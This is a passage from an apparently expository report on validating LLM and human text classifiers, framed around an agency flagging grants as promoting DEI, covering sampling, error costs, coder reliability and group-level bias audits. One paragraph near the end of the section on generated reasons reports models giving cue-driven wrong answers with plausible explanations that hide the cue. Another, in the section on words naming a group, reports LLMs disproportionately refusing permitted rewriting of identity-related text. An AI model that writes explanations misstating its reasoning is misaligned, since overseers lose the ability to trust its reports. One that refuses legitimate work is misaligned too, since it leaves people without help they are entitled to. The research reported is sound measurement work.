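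This method appeals to researchers because the random selection, which they control, makes the estimate right on average however poor the classifier is. A poor classifier only makes the estimate less precise. With 100 hand-coded grants, it can be very imprecise, since finding one more wrong flag would lower the estimated total by 100.

Tests with current LLMs confirm both the benefit and the drawback of correcting estimates with human labels. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three models label news sentences, social media comments and reports of protests, then estimated how the labels varied with factors such as outlet or region. They corrected the estimates with a few hundred human labels. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, a version of design-based supervised learning that used the models' probabilities had smaller errors than the human labels alone. For the protest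 reports, however, the uncorrected LLM labels had even smaller errors. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a review of such methods, traces every failure to either bias (errors that push the estimate one way) or variance (uncertainty that the analysis ignores). Correction removes the bias but adds the noise of a small sample, so it can make estimates less accurate when there was little bias to begin with.

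TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one reported correcting for classification errors.

### How many documents to read

The error rates so far have been exact, but in practice an agency has to estimate them. When the category is rare, a precise estimate requires hand-coding many grants. A random sample of 200 grants would contain about ten that promote DEI. If the classifier flags nine of ten, its estimated recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

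The sample gives a more precise estimate of the false positive rate than of recall, because the other 190 grants do not promote DEI. The classifier wrongly flagged 19 of them, so the interval is roughly 6% to 15%. This is still too wide for the earlier correction. If the false positive rate were 6%, a flagged share of 14% would mean that about 9.5% of all grants promote DEI, but at 15% the corrected share would be negative. To find 100 grants that promote DEI, the coders would have to read about 2,000 at random. If the classifier flagged 90 of those 100, the interval for recall would narrow to between 82% and 95%.

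A sample with no errors can still be consistent with a substantial error rate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *e*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so *n* checks without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 3/*n*. An official who reads 30 flagged grants and agrees with every flag can therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 10%, or 140 wrongly flagged grants.

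The same rule applies to misses. If coders read 100 unflagged grants and find none that promotes DEI, up to 3% of the 8,600 unflagged grants (258) might still do so, and recall could be as low as 64%. In the worked example, only 50 of the 8,600 are misses, and a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than half the time.

The agency learns more from the same reading time if it samples flagged and unflagged grants separately. Suppose the coders read 300 of the 1,400 flagged grants and find that 96 promote DEI, so precision is about 32%, plus or minus five points. They also read 500 of the 8,600 unflagged grants and find three that the classifier missed. Each flagged grant in the sample represents about 4.7 grants in the files, and each unflagged one represents 17.2. Scaling up gives about 448 correct flags and 52 misses, for a recall of 90%. Using the raw counts, 96 out of 99,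 would overstate recall at 97% because the coders read a much larger fraction of the flagged grants.

Even after 800 readings, the interval for recall runs from roughly 75% to 98%, because it rests on only three misses. Establishing precision therefore takes far fewer readings than establishing recall. That suits an agency worried mainly about wrongful cancellations, but not one that claims to have found nearly everything.

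Design-based supervised learning can handle unequal sampling like this because the researcher knows each document's chance of selection. If an official picks whichever files look interesting, nobody knows those chances, and no weighting can turn the results into estimates for the whole collection. Fang and colleagues advise researchers who plan to compare subgroups to sample each subgroup separately as well. For these grants, that would mean a separate sample for the life sciences.

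The results apply only to the classifier that the coders tested. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Model Hacking* that LLM labels vary substantially with the choice of model and prompt. If an agency rewrites its prompt after the test, it has a new classifier with unknown error rates.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Even perfectly known error rates don't settle whether to act on a flag, because wrong flags and misses rarely do equal harm. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong flag, *M* the cost of a miss, and *q* the probability that a document belongs to the category. Flagging the document has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*W*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *qM*. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

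*q* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose a flag only means that an official will read the whole file. A wrong flag then wastes about an hour, and the agency might judge a miss nine times as bad, which would put the cut-off at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a flag means that the agency cancels the grant without reading further, it might judge a wrong flag four times as bad as a miss, which raises the cut-off to 80%. The trained model described earlier gave the prairie grant a probability of 12%, so the grant would be flagged in the first case but not in the second.

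The same method applies to the 1,400 flags in the worked example. If a miss has a weight of 9 and a wrong flag a weight of 1, the classifier's weighted errors total 950 + 450 = 1,400, against 4,500 for flagging nothing. If a wrong flag has a weight of 4 and a miss a weight of 1, they total 3,800 + 50 = 3,850, against 500 for flagging nothing. With those weights, the agency would do better to ignore the list than to cancel every grant on it.

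Statistics cannot supply *W* and *M*. Someone has to decide how bad it is to end a sound project. Most of that harm falls on the grantee, so an agency that counts only the harm to itself will set the cut-off too low.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. For example, about 80% of the documents given a probability of 80% should belong to the category. A hand-coded sample can check this if it contains enough documents at each level. If an LLM returns only "yes" or "no", the agency has no probability to compare with a cut-off. Wang and Li asked their models for a probability for each category. When a model classified a news sentence as factual, or as the writer's opinion, more of the five human coders generally agreed if the probability was higher. There was no such trend among the sentences classified as mixed, so an agency can't assume that a model's probabilities are informative for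 every category.

Researchers often summarise a classifier with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score gives wrong flags and misses the same weight. A strict classifier that flags 278 of the 10,000 grants, 250 of them correctly, would have the same F1 of 0.64 as a broad one that flags 900, 450 of them correctly.

| | Strict | Broad |
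|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 28 | 450 |
| Misses | 250 | 50 |
| Cost if a wrong flag costs 1 and a miss 9 | 2,278 | 900 |
| Cost if a wrong flag costs 4 and a miss 1 | 362 | 1,850 |

The broad classifier is better for choosing files to read, and the strict one is much better for cancelling grants. F1 also changes with prevalence. For the classifier at the start of this section, it is 0.47 when 5% of grants promote DEI and 0.84 when 30% do. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that a researcher's findings can be biased even when the classifier has a respectable F1, as Perspective did at 0.79.

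An agency could instead choose a cut-off that limits the share of wrong flags on its list. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show how to do this with any prediction model, and apply their method to data on hiring and drug discovery. Roughly, the method compares each new document's score with the scores of labelled documents that are outside the category. The evidence for flagging the new document is stronger when fewer of those documents score as high. The method then sets the cut-off so that, on average, the share of wrong flags stays within a limit the user chooses. If the scores don't separate documents in the category well from those outside it, the list will be short or empty.

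This is better than picking a cut-off by feel, but the guarantee covers only the list as a whole. With a limit of 10%, a list of 300 grants could easily include 30 that were wrongly flagged, and no grantee could learn from the guarantee whether theirs was one of them. The guarantee also holds only if the labelled and new documents behave like draws from the same pool, which they will not if applicants have changed their wording since the coders labelled the sample.

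Camuffo and colleagues, who study business strategy, advise against using LLM labels to decide high-stakes questions about individuals, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, where a person should be accountable for the outcome. They say the labels should have at most an advisory role, under strict human oversight. They give the same advice for concepts whose meaning experts dispute, which would probably include "promotes DEI". This advice is a judgment about acceptable use rather than a finding from their experiments, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. To find out whether a particular flag is right, an agency needs someone to read the grant and apply the codebook.

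## Experiments on human coders and on language models as coders

Every error rate in the last section came from comparing a classifier's flags with human labels, which assumes that those labels are correct. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving several trained coders the same text and by changing details that should not affect a label.

### Trained coders and the same text

The Manifesto Project, one of the largest coding efforts in political science, has labelled nearly 4,000 election manifestos from more than 50 countries. Its coders divide each manifesto into short units, each expressing one idea, and put every unit into one of 56 categories, such as "Economic Goals" or "Labour Groups: Positive". *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) notes that a single expert codes each manifesto, so the data cannot show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

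Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, asked coders trained by the project to label text that the project used as an example in its own coding instructions. Seventeen coders labelled a British excerpt and twelve a New Zealand one, both already divided into units, and the researchers compared each coder's labels with the project's master version. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, report a median kappa of 0.43 for the British text and 0.54 for the New Zealand one. They also recalculated the plain agreement from the released labels and found that, on average, a coder matched the master version on 47% of the 107 British units and 60% of the 72 New Zealand units.

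These figures are well below the usual standards. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives the common thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha as 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem in the project's data and that the coding scheme should be much simpler.

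The errors also affected the project's best-known product, a score that places each manifesto between left and right. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis (Benoit 2011), presents a test in which the master coding gave a text a score of 25.2, on the right, while the median coder's score was about 6. One researcher produced the master coding, so nobody can tell from the comparison alone whether she or the other coders understood the text better.

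Li and Fang found a different sign of inconsistency in a sample of 150,000 units from recent manifestos. In 590 cases, a manifesto contained identical wording more than once, and in 161 of these the copies received different categories. Some of those differences may be correct, since the surrounding text can change what a sentence means.

In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge argue that the project's estimates of party positions have proved robust and valid in a wide variety of research, although all contain some error. This can be true even if agreement on single sentences is poor, because opposite mistakes partly cancel over a whole manifesto.

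People agree more when the task is simpler. Benoit and colleagues replaced a 56-category scheme with a shorter one, in which readers decide whether a sentence concerns economic policy, social policy or neither, then rate it on a five-point scale. They gave 18,263 sentences from British manifestos to a few experts and many crowdworkers. The crowd's combined judgments produced party positions indistinguishable from the experts'. Individual crowdworkers can be erratic, but their average approaches the true value as more of them read each sentence, unless they are biased in the same direction. Benoit and colleagues stress that researchers need to check for this.

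High agreement doesn't make labels right. In his slides, Benoit describes a perfectly reliable procedure that puts every sentence under "Economic growth: positive". Real coders can make a similar mistake without realising it. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) describes a common practice in which researchers adjust the coding until agreement reaches some threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and then ignore them. The paper shows that this can produce severely biased estimates. Coders of grants, for example, could raise their agreement by counting any mention of a tribal college as promoting DEI. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it has little to do with a project's stated aims.

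### Party names and coders' own views

Coders may also respond to things that the codebook tells them to ignore. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave each of ten coders 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. They attached party names at random and left some statements without one. Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration if it carried the name of the Greens. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no detectable effect. The name of the populist radical right party did have an effect, but accounts of its direction conflict. According to the published abstract, coders chose the anti-immigration category less often for that party. Later researchers report that coders chose it more often, as one would expect if they were relying on the party's reputation. The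 coders seemed to use party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

*Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and about 2,000 in the United States. Some participants read clear statements, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be more difficult. Others read vague ones, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. Under a strict codebook, the vague statements express no position. Half of the experimental conditions replaced the party's name with an "X".

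People nearly always labelled the clear statements correctly but usually read a position into the vague ones. Hiding the party's name only reduced the share who did so from 85% to 80%. Participants whose politics were far from the party's were no worse at identifying its position overall, though with vague statements this distance had small effects that differed between the two countries. So political bias among coders is real but not always large, and unclear text may be the bigger problem. Someone who infers that the Republican statement opposes more immigration is breaking the strict rule, but is probably right about the party. Van der Velden and colleagues use the term "valid disagreement" for cases where a text supports more than one reasonable reading.

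Bias may be stronger for other subjects. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte 2026) cites 2022 work by Sap and colleagues showing that coders' identities and beliefs affect how they label harmful language. For this reason, *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* recommends recording who the coders are, whatever the task.

Patterns like these are worse for a classifier than careless mistakes. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, show that a trained model can tolerate a good deal of disagreement among coders if it looks like random noise. If the disagreement follows a pattern, the model learns the pattern along with the concept, and its test results look better than they should because the test labels contain the same pattern. If coders tend to assume that any project at a tribal college promotes DEI, a model trained on their labels will classify such projects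 the same way, and the benchmark will count those classifications as correct.

### Two careful teams with different codebooks

Unbiased coders can still disagree about a politically contested construct. Suppose two teams code the same 1,000 grant abstracts. Team A uses the earlier rule about stated aims and puts 100 abstracts in the category. Team B also counts any staffing or outreach plan that would change which social groups take part or benefit, and it puts 250 abstracts in the category, including all of Team A's. Within each team, the coders agree almost perfectly.

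The teams disagree about 150 abstracts, so they agree on 85%. They would agree on 70% by chance (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75), which makes kappa (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.50. More training would not raise kappa, because both teams applied their codebooks correctly. A classifier that reproduced Team B's labels perfectly would have a precision of 100% by Team B's codebook and 40% by Team A's. An agency that reports only its classifier's agreement with its own coders therefore leaves out the choice of codebook, which matters most to the 150 grantees whose abstracts the teams label differently.

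Publishing the codebook would let those grantees see that choice and argue against it, but it would also help applicants reword their abstracts. It cannot settle which definition the agency should use, because that is a question of law and policy.

An agency could recruit coders with opposed political views, so that no single outlook decides the labels. This is a good way to find ambiguous rules, since the coders are likely to argue about them. But if the agency takes a majority vote, the label in close cases depends on how many coders with each view it hired. Van der Velden and colleagues would rather keep the different readings in the data than reduce them to one answer.

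Researchers can report disagreement alongside their results. Artstein notes that a single agreement figure can hide differences between easy and hard items, or between one coder and the rest, and recommends studying where coders disagree and why. This could show an agency that coders agree about mentoring schemes but not about staffing plans. The agency would still have to decide whether to cancel a grant when its coders disagree about it.

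The most cautious policy is to flag only the cases on which all coders agree. If three coders each wrongly include 10% of the grants outside the category, and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly include the same grant only 0.1% of the time. But if they share a misunderstanding, the figure could stay at 10%. Van der Velden and colleagues warn that agreement among similar people may reflect only their similarity. If the agency flagged only the abstracts that Teams A and B agree on, it would flag Team A's 100 and so adopt the narrower definition without saying so. That may be a sensible way to limit harm, but by Team B's definition it would miss 150 clear cases.

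### Where language models match people

Language models can code text much faster and more cheaply than people, and in many tests they have done it at least as well. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) summarises several of these results, though it criticises how researchers interpret them. Given tweets and a two-sentence prompt, a GPT model was more consistent between runs than trained coders were with one another, and it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers. GPT-4 classified political affiliation with 93% accuracy, better than expert coders, and used indirect clues that an ordinary trained model missed, such as Bible quotations that signalled conservatism. In tests of sentiment, GPT's scores correlated with human scores at up to 0.77.

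The result on political affiliation is particularly good evidence because an author's affiliation is a fact, so the test does not depend on a coder's interpretation and a model can do better than the coders. In the same study, by Törnberg, GPT-4 was also more reliable than the human classifiers and no more biased, according to Zaghouani. Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg found close agreement between LLMs and experts on political texts. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs can match or exceed crowdworkers and experts on many tasks, while saving a lot of time and money.

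Most of these tests used models from 2023 or 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the tests probably understate what current models can do on the same tasks. Human coders also make mistakes, as the manifesto experiment shows. An agency that rejected LLMs because they make mistakes, and gave the work to hurried staff without a codebook, could easily end up with worse labels.

Kotte cites a test across 25 social science benchmarks that found LLMs promising but uneven, and notes that Pangakis and colleagues argued as early as 2023 that researchers must validate LLM labels for each task. Li and Fang suggest that results are uneven partly because LLMs do best on familiar tasks with a few intuitive labels, while codebooks often draw distinctions that ordinary language doesn't.

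### Following somebody else's codebook

Halterman and Keith tested this with codebooks that political scientists use, including part of the Manifesto Project's. According to Li and Fang's summary of the results, models with downloadable weights performed weakly when given only instructions, and improved after training on labelled examples.

Li and Fang then tried eight commercial models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, on manifesto sentences in 32 languages. Each model received a prompt with the titles of all 56 categories, rules for deciding between them and eight short examples. They checked whether each model chose the same category as the project's coder, and whether it at least chose the right one of seven policy areas, such as the economy or welfare.

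| Classifier | Same category | Right policy area |
|---|---|---|
| Four cheaper LLMs | 21–34% | 38–57% |
| Four stronger LLMs | 31–48% | 53–65% |
| ManifestoBERTa, a model trained on the project's labels | 52% | 68% |

The two groups of LLMs labelled the same 30,000 sentences, and ManifestoBERTa labelled a separate set. The best LLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the project's category for 48% of the sentences. Human coders achieved 47% on the British excerpt and 60% on the New Zealand one, but these results are only loosely comparable with the LLM's. The humans labelled two English-language texts, while Li and Fang deliberately included many examples of rare categories, which makes the task harder. The models also saw each sentence without the surrounding text.

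Even when Li and Fang told the four cheaper models the correct policy area and listed only the categories within it, the models chose the wrong category for 45% to 50% of the sentences. The most frequent mistake for all eight models was to label a sentence against economic growth as one about protecting the environment. The stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba did this in 60% to 64% of such sentences, compared with 38% to 51% for their cheaper counterparts, although the stronger models were more accurate overall. Because all eight models tend to make this mistake, taking a vote among them would do little to correct it.

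Both categories can involve limits on industry for the sake of nature, so a model could easily confuse them, but the codebook separates them. A rule separating a grant's aims from its staffing would draw the same sort of distinction. DOGE's prompt did not define DEI and gave the model no such rule.

These results do not show the limit of what LLMs can do. OpenAI and Google had already released stronger models when the paper appeared in November 2026, and Li and Fang ran all eight models they tested at low reasoning settings to keep costs down. More reasoning raised accuracy from 21% to 35% for Mistral's cheaper model and by one to three percentage points for the other three cheaper models. They did not test whether including the project's full handbook in the prompt would have helped the stronger models.

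### Labels that change with the prompt or the model

An LLM's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its labels change. Li and Fang varied temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. In six comparisons, raising it from 0 to 0.7 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed between 24% and 36% of the individual labels. They also reversed the order in which the prompt listed the categories within each policy area. This changed the accuracy of OpenAI's cheaper model by only 0.3 points but changed 24% of its labels.

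A researcher estimating a total might not notice the difference, but it could mean that a grantee's outcome depended on the order of a list. A yes-or-no question leaves fewer ways for a label to change than a choice among 56 categories, so these percentages should not be applied to a DEI screen. An agency can cheaply measure the effect on its own screen by running the same grants through several equivalent prompts and counting how many flags change.

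Camuffo and colleagues found much larger effects in business research, where minor choices of prompt or model moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They worry that researchers will try one prompt after another until they get the finding they want. An official under pressure to produce savings could do the same until the list of flagged grants was long enough. Combining labels from several models and prompts can make results depend less on any single choice. Camuffo and colleagues cite a study of business plans in which combined labels came closer to expert judgment than single LLM labels. This approach helps with errors that differ between models, but not with shared ones like the confusion over economic growth.

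In some cases, rewording the prompt reverses the direction of the error. Pita describes studies of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care and respect for authority. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each type, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as concerning authority. When shown all the types together, it applied the authority label far too often, and at most 19% of those labels were correct. Its labels for care stayed fairly stable. People also found authority harder than care, but the best human coder had an F1 score of 0.67 for authority, against 0.25 for the best LLM. These figures come from GPT-4 and other superseded models, but it is still true that a prompt can work well for one category and badly for another.

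Models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they tend to make. Kotte tested three small open models on six tasks using tweets, with four prompts, for a total of 72 combinations of model, task and prompt. One concern was social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that sounds most acceptable. The table shows the results for detecting hate speech, which made up 43% of the tweets. The precision figures are calculated from Kotte's error rates.

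| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Estimated share of hate speech | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 32% | 24% | 43% | 68% |
| Mistral | 5% | 60% | 75% | 54% |
| Qwen | 7% | 53% | 71% | 57% |

Zephyr's estimate of the total was exactly right, but about a third of its flags were wrong. On offensive language, it missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest. All three models also underestimated opposition to abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets on the subject as opposed, while the models' estimates ranged from 28% to 44% with a neutral prompt. Adding a reminder about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate from 44% to 37%, and none of the prompts corrected the underestimate for every model.

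These models have about seven billion parameters each and are far weaker than the LLMs an agency would probably use now, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of newer systems. The experiment does show that error rates measured on one model cannot be assumed to hold for another. An agency that replaced Mistral with Zephyr could go from flagging too much to flagging too little without changing its codebook. LLMs may also share a weakness with human coders, since Zaghouani cites evidence that party names influence how LLMs label political texts.

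### Correct labels and generated reasons

A model can agree with human coders for reasons unrelated to the construct, which Pita calls a shortcut. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models, including an early one called BERT, to judge whether one sentence logically followed from another. The models learned to answer yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. On new examples where that rule gave the wrong answer, their accuracy fell below 10%, while human experts scored 97%. Newer models are far better at such tasks, but a shortcut is still hard to detect when it gives the right answer on most of the test documents. If most grants that mention tribal colleges do promote DEI, a classifier that responds only to those words will look accurate, but it will misclassify the prairie project.

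People and models can also make the same mistake. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human readers judged from transcripts whether two people on a speed date were attracted to each other. ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with the readers' scores, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pairs had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the readers agreed partly because both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

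Asking a model to explain its label is not a reliable way to check for shortcuts, because the explanation comes from the same model reading the same text. If the label comes first, the model writes a reason for a label it has already given. If the reason comes first, it may still leave out what influenced the answer. Zaghouani summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 that put misleading cues into prompts. The models often gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested and wrote a plausible argument for it without mentioning the cue. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks, and larger models sometimes relied on it less. Those models are now old, and written reasoning often does improve answers, but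 neither fact makes a particular explanation a reliable record of how the model reached its label.

A convincing reason is evidence that a flag is correct only if correct flags come with convincing reasons more often than wrong flags do. Of the 1,400 flagged grants in the previous section, 450 (32%) belong in the category. If the model writes convincing reasons for 95% of both the correct and the wrong flags, 32% of the flags with convincing reasons are still correct. If it writes them for 95% of the correct flags but only 60% of the wrong ones, the share rises to 43%. An agency can check this by having people code a sample of flagged grants without seeing the reasons, then comparing how often the reasons for correct and wrong flags are convincing.

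Pita proposes splitting the construct into parts so that the model's work is easier to check. For the DEI codebook, the model would first quote any passage stating an aim of the project. It would then answer separately whether that aim is to change who takes part or benefits, and whether "who" refers to social groups. A written rule would flag the grant only if both answers were yes. For the prairie project, the quoted aim would be to measure how diverse grasses affect soil carbon, and an official could see at once that this aim does not meet the rule.

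The quotation is more useful than a general explanation because the official can compare it with the abstract and apply the codebook to it directly. It doesn't prove that the model based its label on that passage. The model may also have missed another passage that matters, which the official could find only by reading the rest of the abstract.

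## Errors that fall unevenly on groups

The overall false positive rate of 10% in the worked example could hide a much higher rate for a small group, as well as the gap between the life sciences and other fields. Suppose 400 of the 9,500 grants that do not promote DEI come from tribal colleges, and the classifier treats the words "tribal college" as evidence of DEI. It might wrongly flag 160 of those 400 (40%) and 790 of the other 9,100 (9%). A random sample of 200 grants would contain only about eight of the 400, so the agency has to check for this problem deliberately.

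### Auditing a classifier by group

The agency starts an audit by choosing which groups to examine. A document can be connected to a group through its author, its subject or its language, and these may point to different groups. The prairie abstract mentions tribal colleges, but a state university may have submitted it. The agency should choose the groups before it looks at the errors, because anyone who checks enough groups will find one with a high error rate by chance.

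Information about authors' backgrounds is often missing. An agency knows which institution applied for a grant, but researchers who study social media usually have to guess who an author is from the text. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that recognising a dialect from writing is difficult and contested. An audit that relies on such guesses measures errors on texts that resemble a group's writing, which is not quite the same as measuring errors on texts the group wrote.

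Next, coders label documents from each group without seeing the classifier's flags. The number they need depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of documents outside the category that they need in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

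If 5% of grants promote DEI, coders have to read about 720 per group to find 680 that do not. Comparing recall takes much more reading. Distinguishing a recall of 90% from one of 85% requires 680 grants per group that do promote DEI, and coders sampling at random would have to read about 13,600 per group to find them. Wider gaps can be detected with fewer grants, and roughly 30 per group would probably reveal the difference between 40% and 9% in the example above.

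When many groups are compared, the highest and lowest error rates will differ by chance even if the true rates are equal. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The highest and lowest observed rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per group, and by 4.6 points with 400. To test whether an observed gap could be due to chance, evaluators can shuffle the errors among the groups many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

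The agency then compares the false positive rate, recall and precision for each group. It needs all three because a classifier that flags almost nothing from one group will have a low false positive rate for that group but miss nearly everything it should flag.

Finally, someone reads the misclassified documents, because error rates don't show what caused the errors. If most of the wrongly flagged grants mention tribal colleges, they can test whether the word "tribal" caused the flags by replacing it with "community" in each abstract, running the classifier again, and checking whether the flags disappear.

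### Words that name a group

A keyword list that contains "tribal" flags every text that uses the word, including harmless ones. A trained model can learn to make the same mistake. Sabadin and colleagues cite 2018 work by Dixon and others, which found that if words naming a group appear disproportionately often in the abusive training examples, a model can treat those words as signs of toxicity even in harmless sentences.

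Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems on public sets of short test sentences in eleven languages. The sets included hateful sentences without slurs or insults, and harmless sentences that resembled hate, for example because they mentioned a minority or quoted a hateful remark to reject it. In English, a simple list of offensive words flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones. It caught hateful sentences mostly through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. Removing those words would therefore reduce both the false alarms and the number of hateful sentences caught.

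Newer systems did better, but they still confused harmless sentences with hateful ones. PolyGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe messages, missed under 1% of the hateful English sentences but flagged 61% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard 8B, a similar model, missed 9% of the hateful sentences and flagged 26% of the harmless ones. The models' developers built them to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. The test sentences are also deliberately difficult, so the rates would be lower on ordinary text, but individual native speakers averaged 99% accuracy across the hateful and harmless English sentences.

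Words about identity can also affect whether an LLM gives a usable answer. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine LLMs on rewriting hateful text without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the text targeted a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. Rewriting differs from classification, but an agency should still count refusals separately for each group.

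### Dialect and biased labels

The best-known audit of this kind concerns African American English, a dialect common among, but not unique to, Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, and compared the classifiers' errors across dialects.

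| | Smaller collection, label "offensive" | Larger collection, label "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| False positive rate, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy, African American English | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, white-aligned English | 87.5% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it labelled nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive. This is possible because the crowdworkers had labelled 77% of all tweets in the smaller collection offensive, and tweets in African American English were especially likely to get that label. If a classifier labels too many of these tweets offensive, its labels will still usually match the crowdworkers' labels.

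The labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers label 1,351 of the tweets and found that the labels depended on what the workers knew about the author. Workers given no further information said 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% for workers who also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and 30.1% for those encouraged to think about the author's likely race. The experiment cannot establish which labels were right, and some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced.

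*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that coders who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The coders' race made no difference to their ratings of these posts, so hiring a more racially diverse group may not be enough to fix the labels.

The false positive rates in the table could understate the harm because the test labels came from the same crowdworkers as the training labels. An agency needs new labels from people who know how the group writes.

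*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight newer systems, four general-purpose LLMs and four built for moderation. The test used 300 posts containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, meaning that they use the word among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. Agreement between the systems and these judgments, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance level), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, on which nearly every system did worse than chance.

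The comparison somewhat disadvantages the systems. The community members were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often cannot know. Three of the moderation systems gave no direct answer about reclaimed use, so Chance and Chang had to count a general warning as a judgment that the post was derogatory. The LLMs, including GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones. But the general-purpose LLMs answered the question directly and still did no better as a class.

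Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt brought some systems closer to the community's labels and moved others further away. When Chance and Chang added to the prompt that reclaimed language was allowed, the F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma rose from 0.45 to 0.64. That gain overstates the improvement, because the system's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. An agency that reduces a high false positive rate for one group should check recall again for that group.

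### Second-language writing

People writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which can lead a classifier to misclassify their work as AI-written. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven programs designed to detect AI-written text. They used 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 written by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61% for the TOEFL essays and 5% for the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18.

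Many of these detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI-written text and text with a limited vocabulary both tend to be predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays more native-sounding words, the share flagged as AI-written fell from 61% to 12%, even though AI had now altered them. Simplifying the words in the American essays raised the share from 5% to 57%. These experiments are stronger evidence about the cause than the original comparison, in which the two groups also differed in age and essay topic.

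The samples were small, and detectors have changed since then. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of fewer than 300 words. Turnitin advises against using its detector on texts under that length, but many grant abstracts are that short.

A much larger study confirms that style affects detectors, though not always in the same direction. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions that native speakers had edited professionally. Author and content stayed the same, so any change in a detector's output came from the editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered the rate for one detector,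 MAGE, by at least nine percentage points and raised it for another, LastDE+, by about seven.

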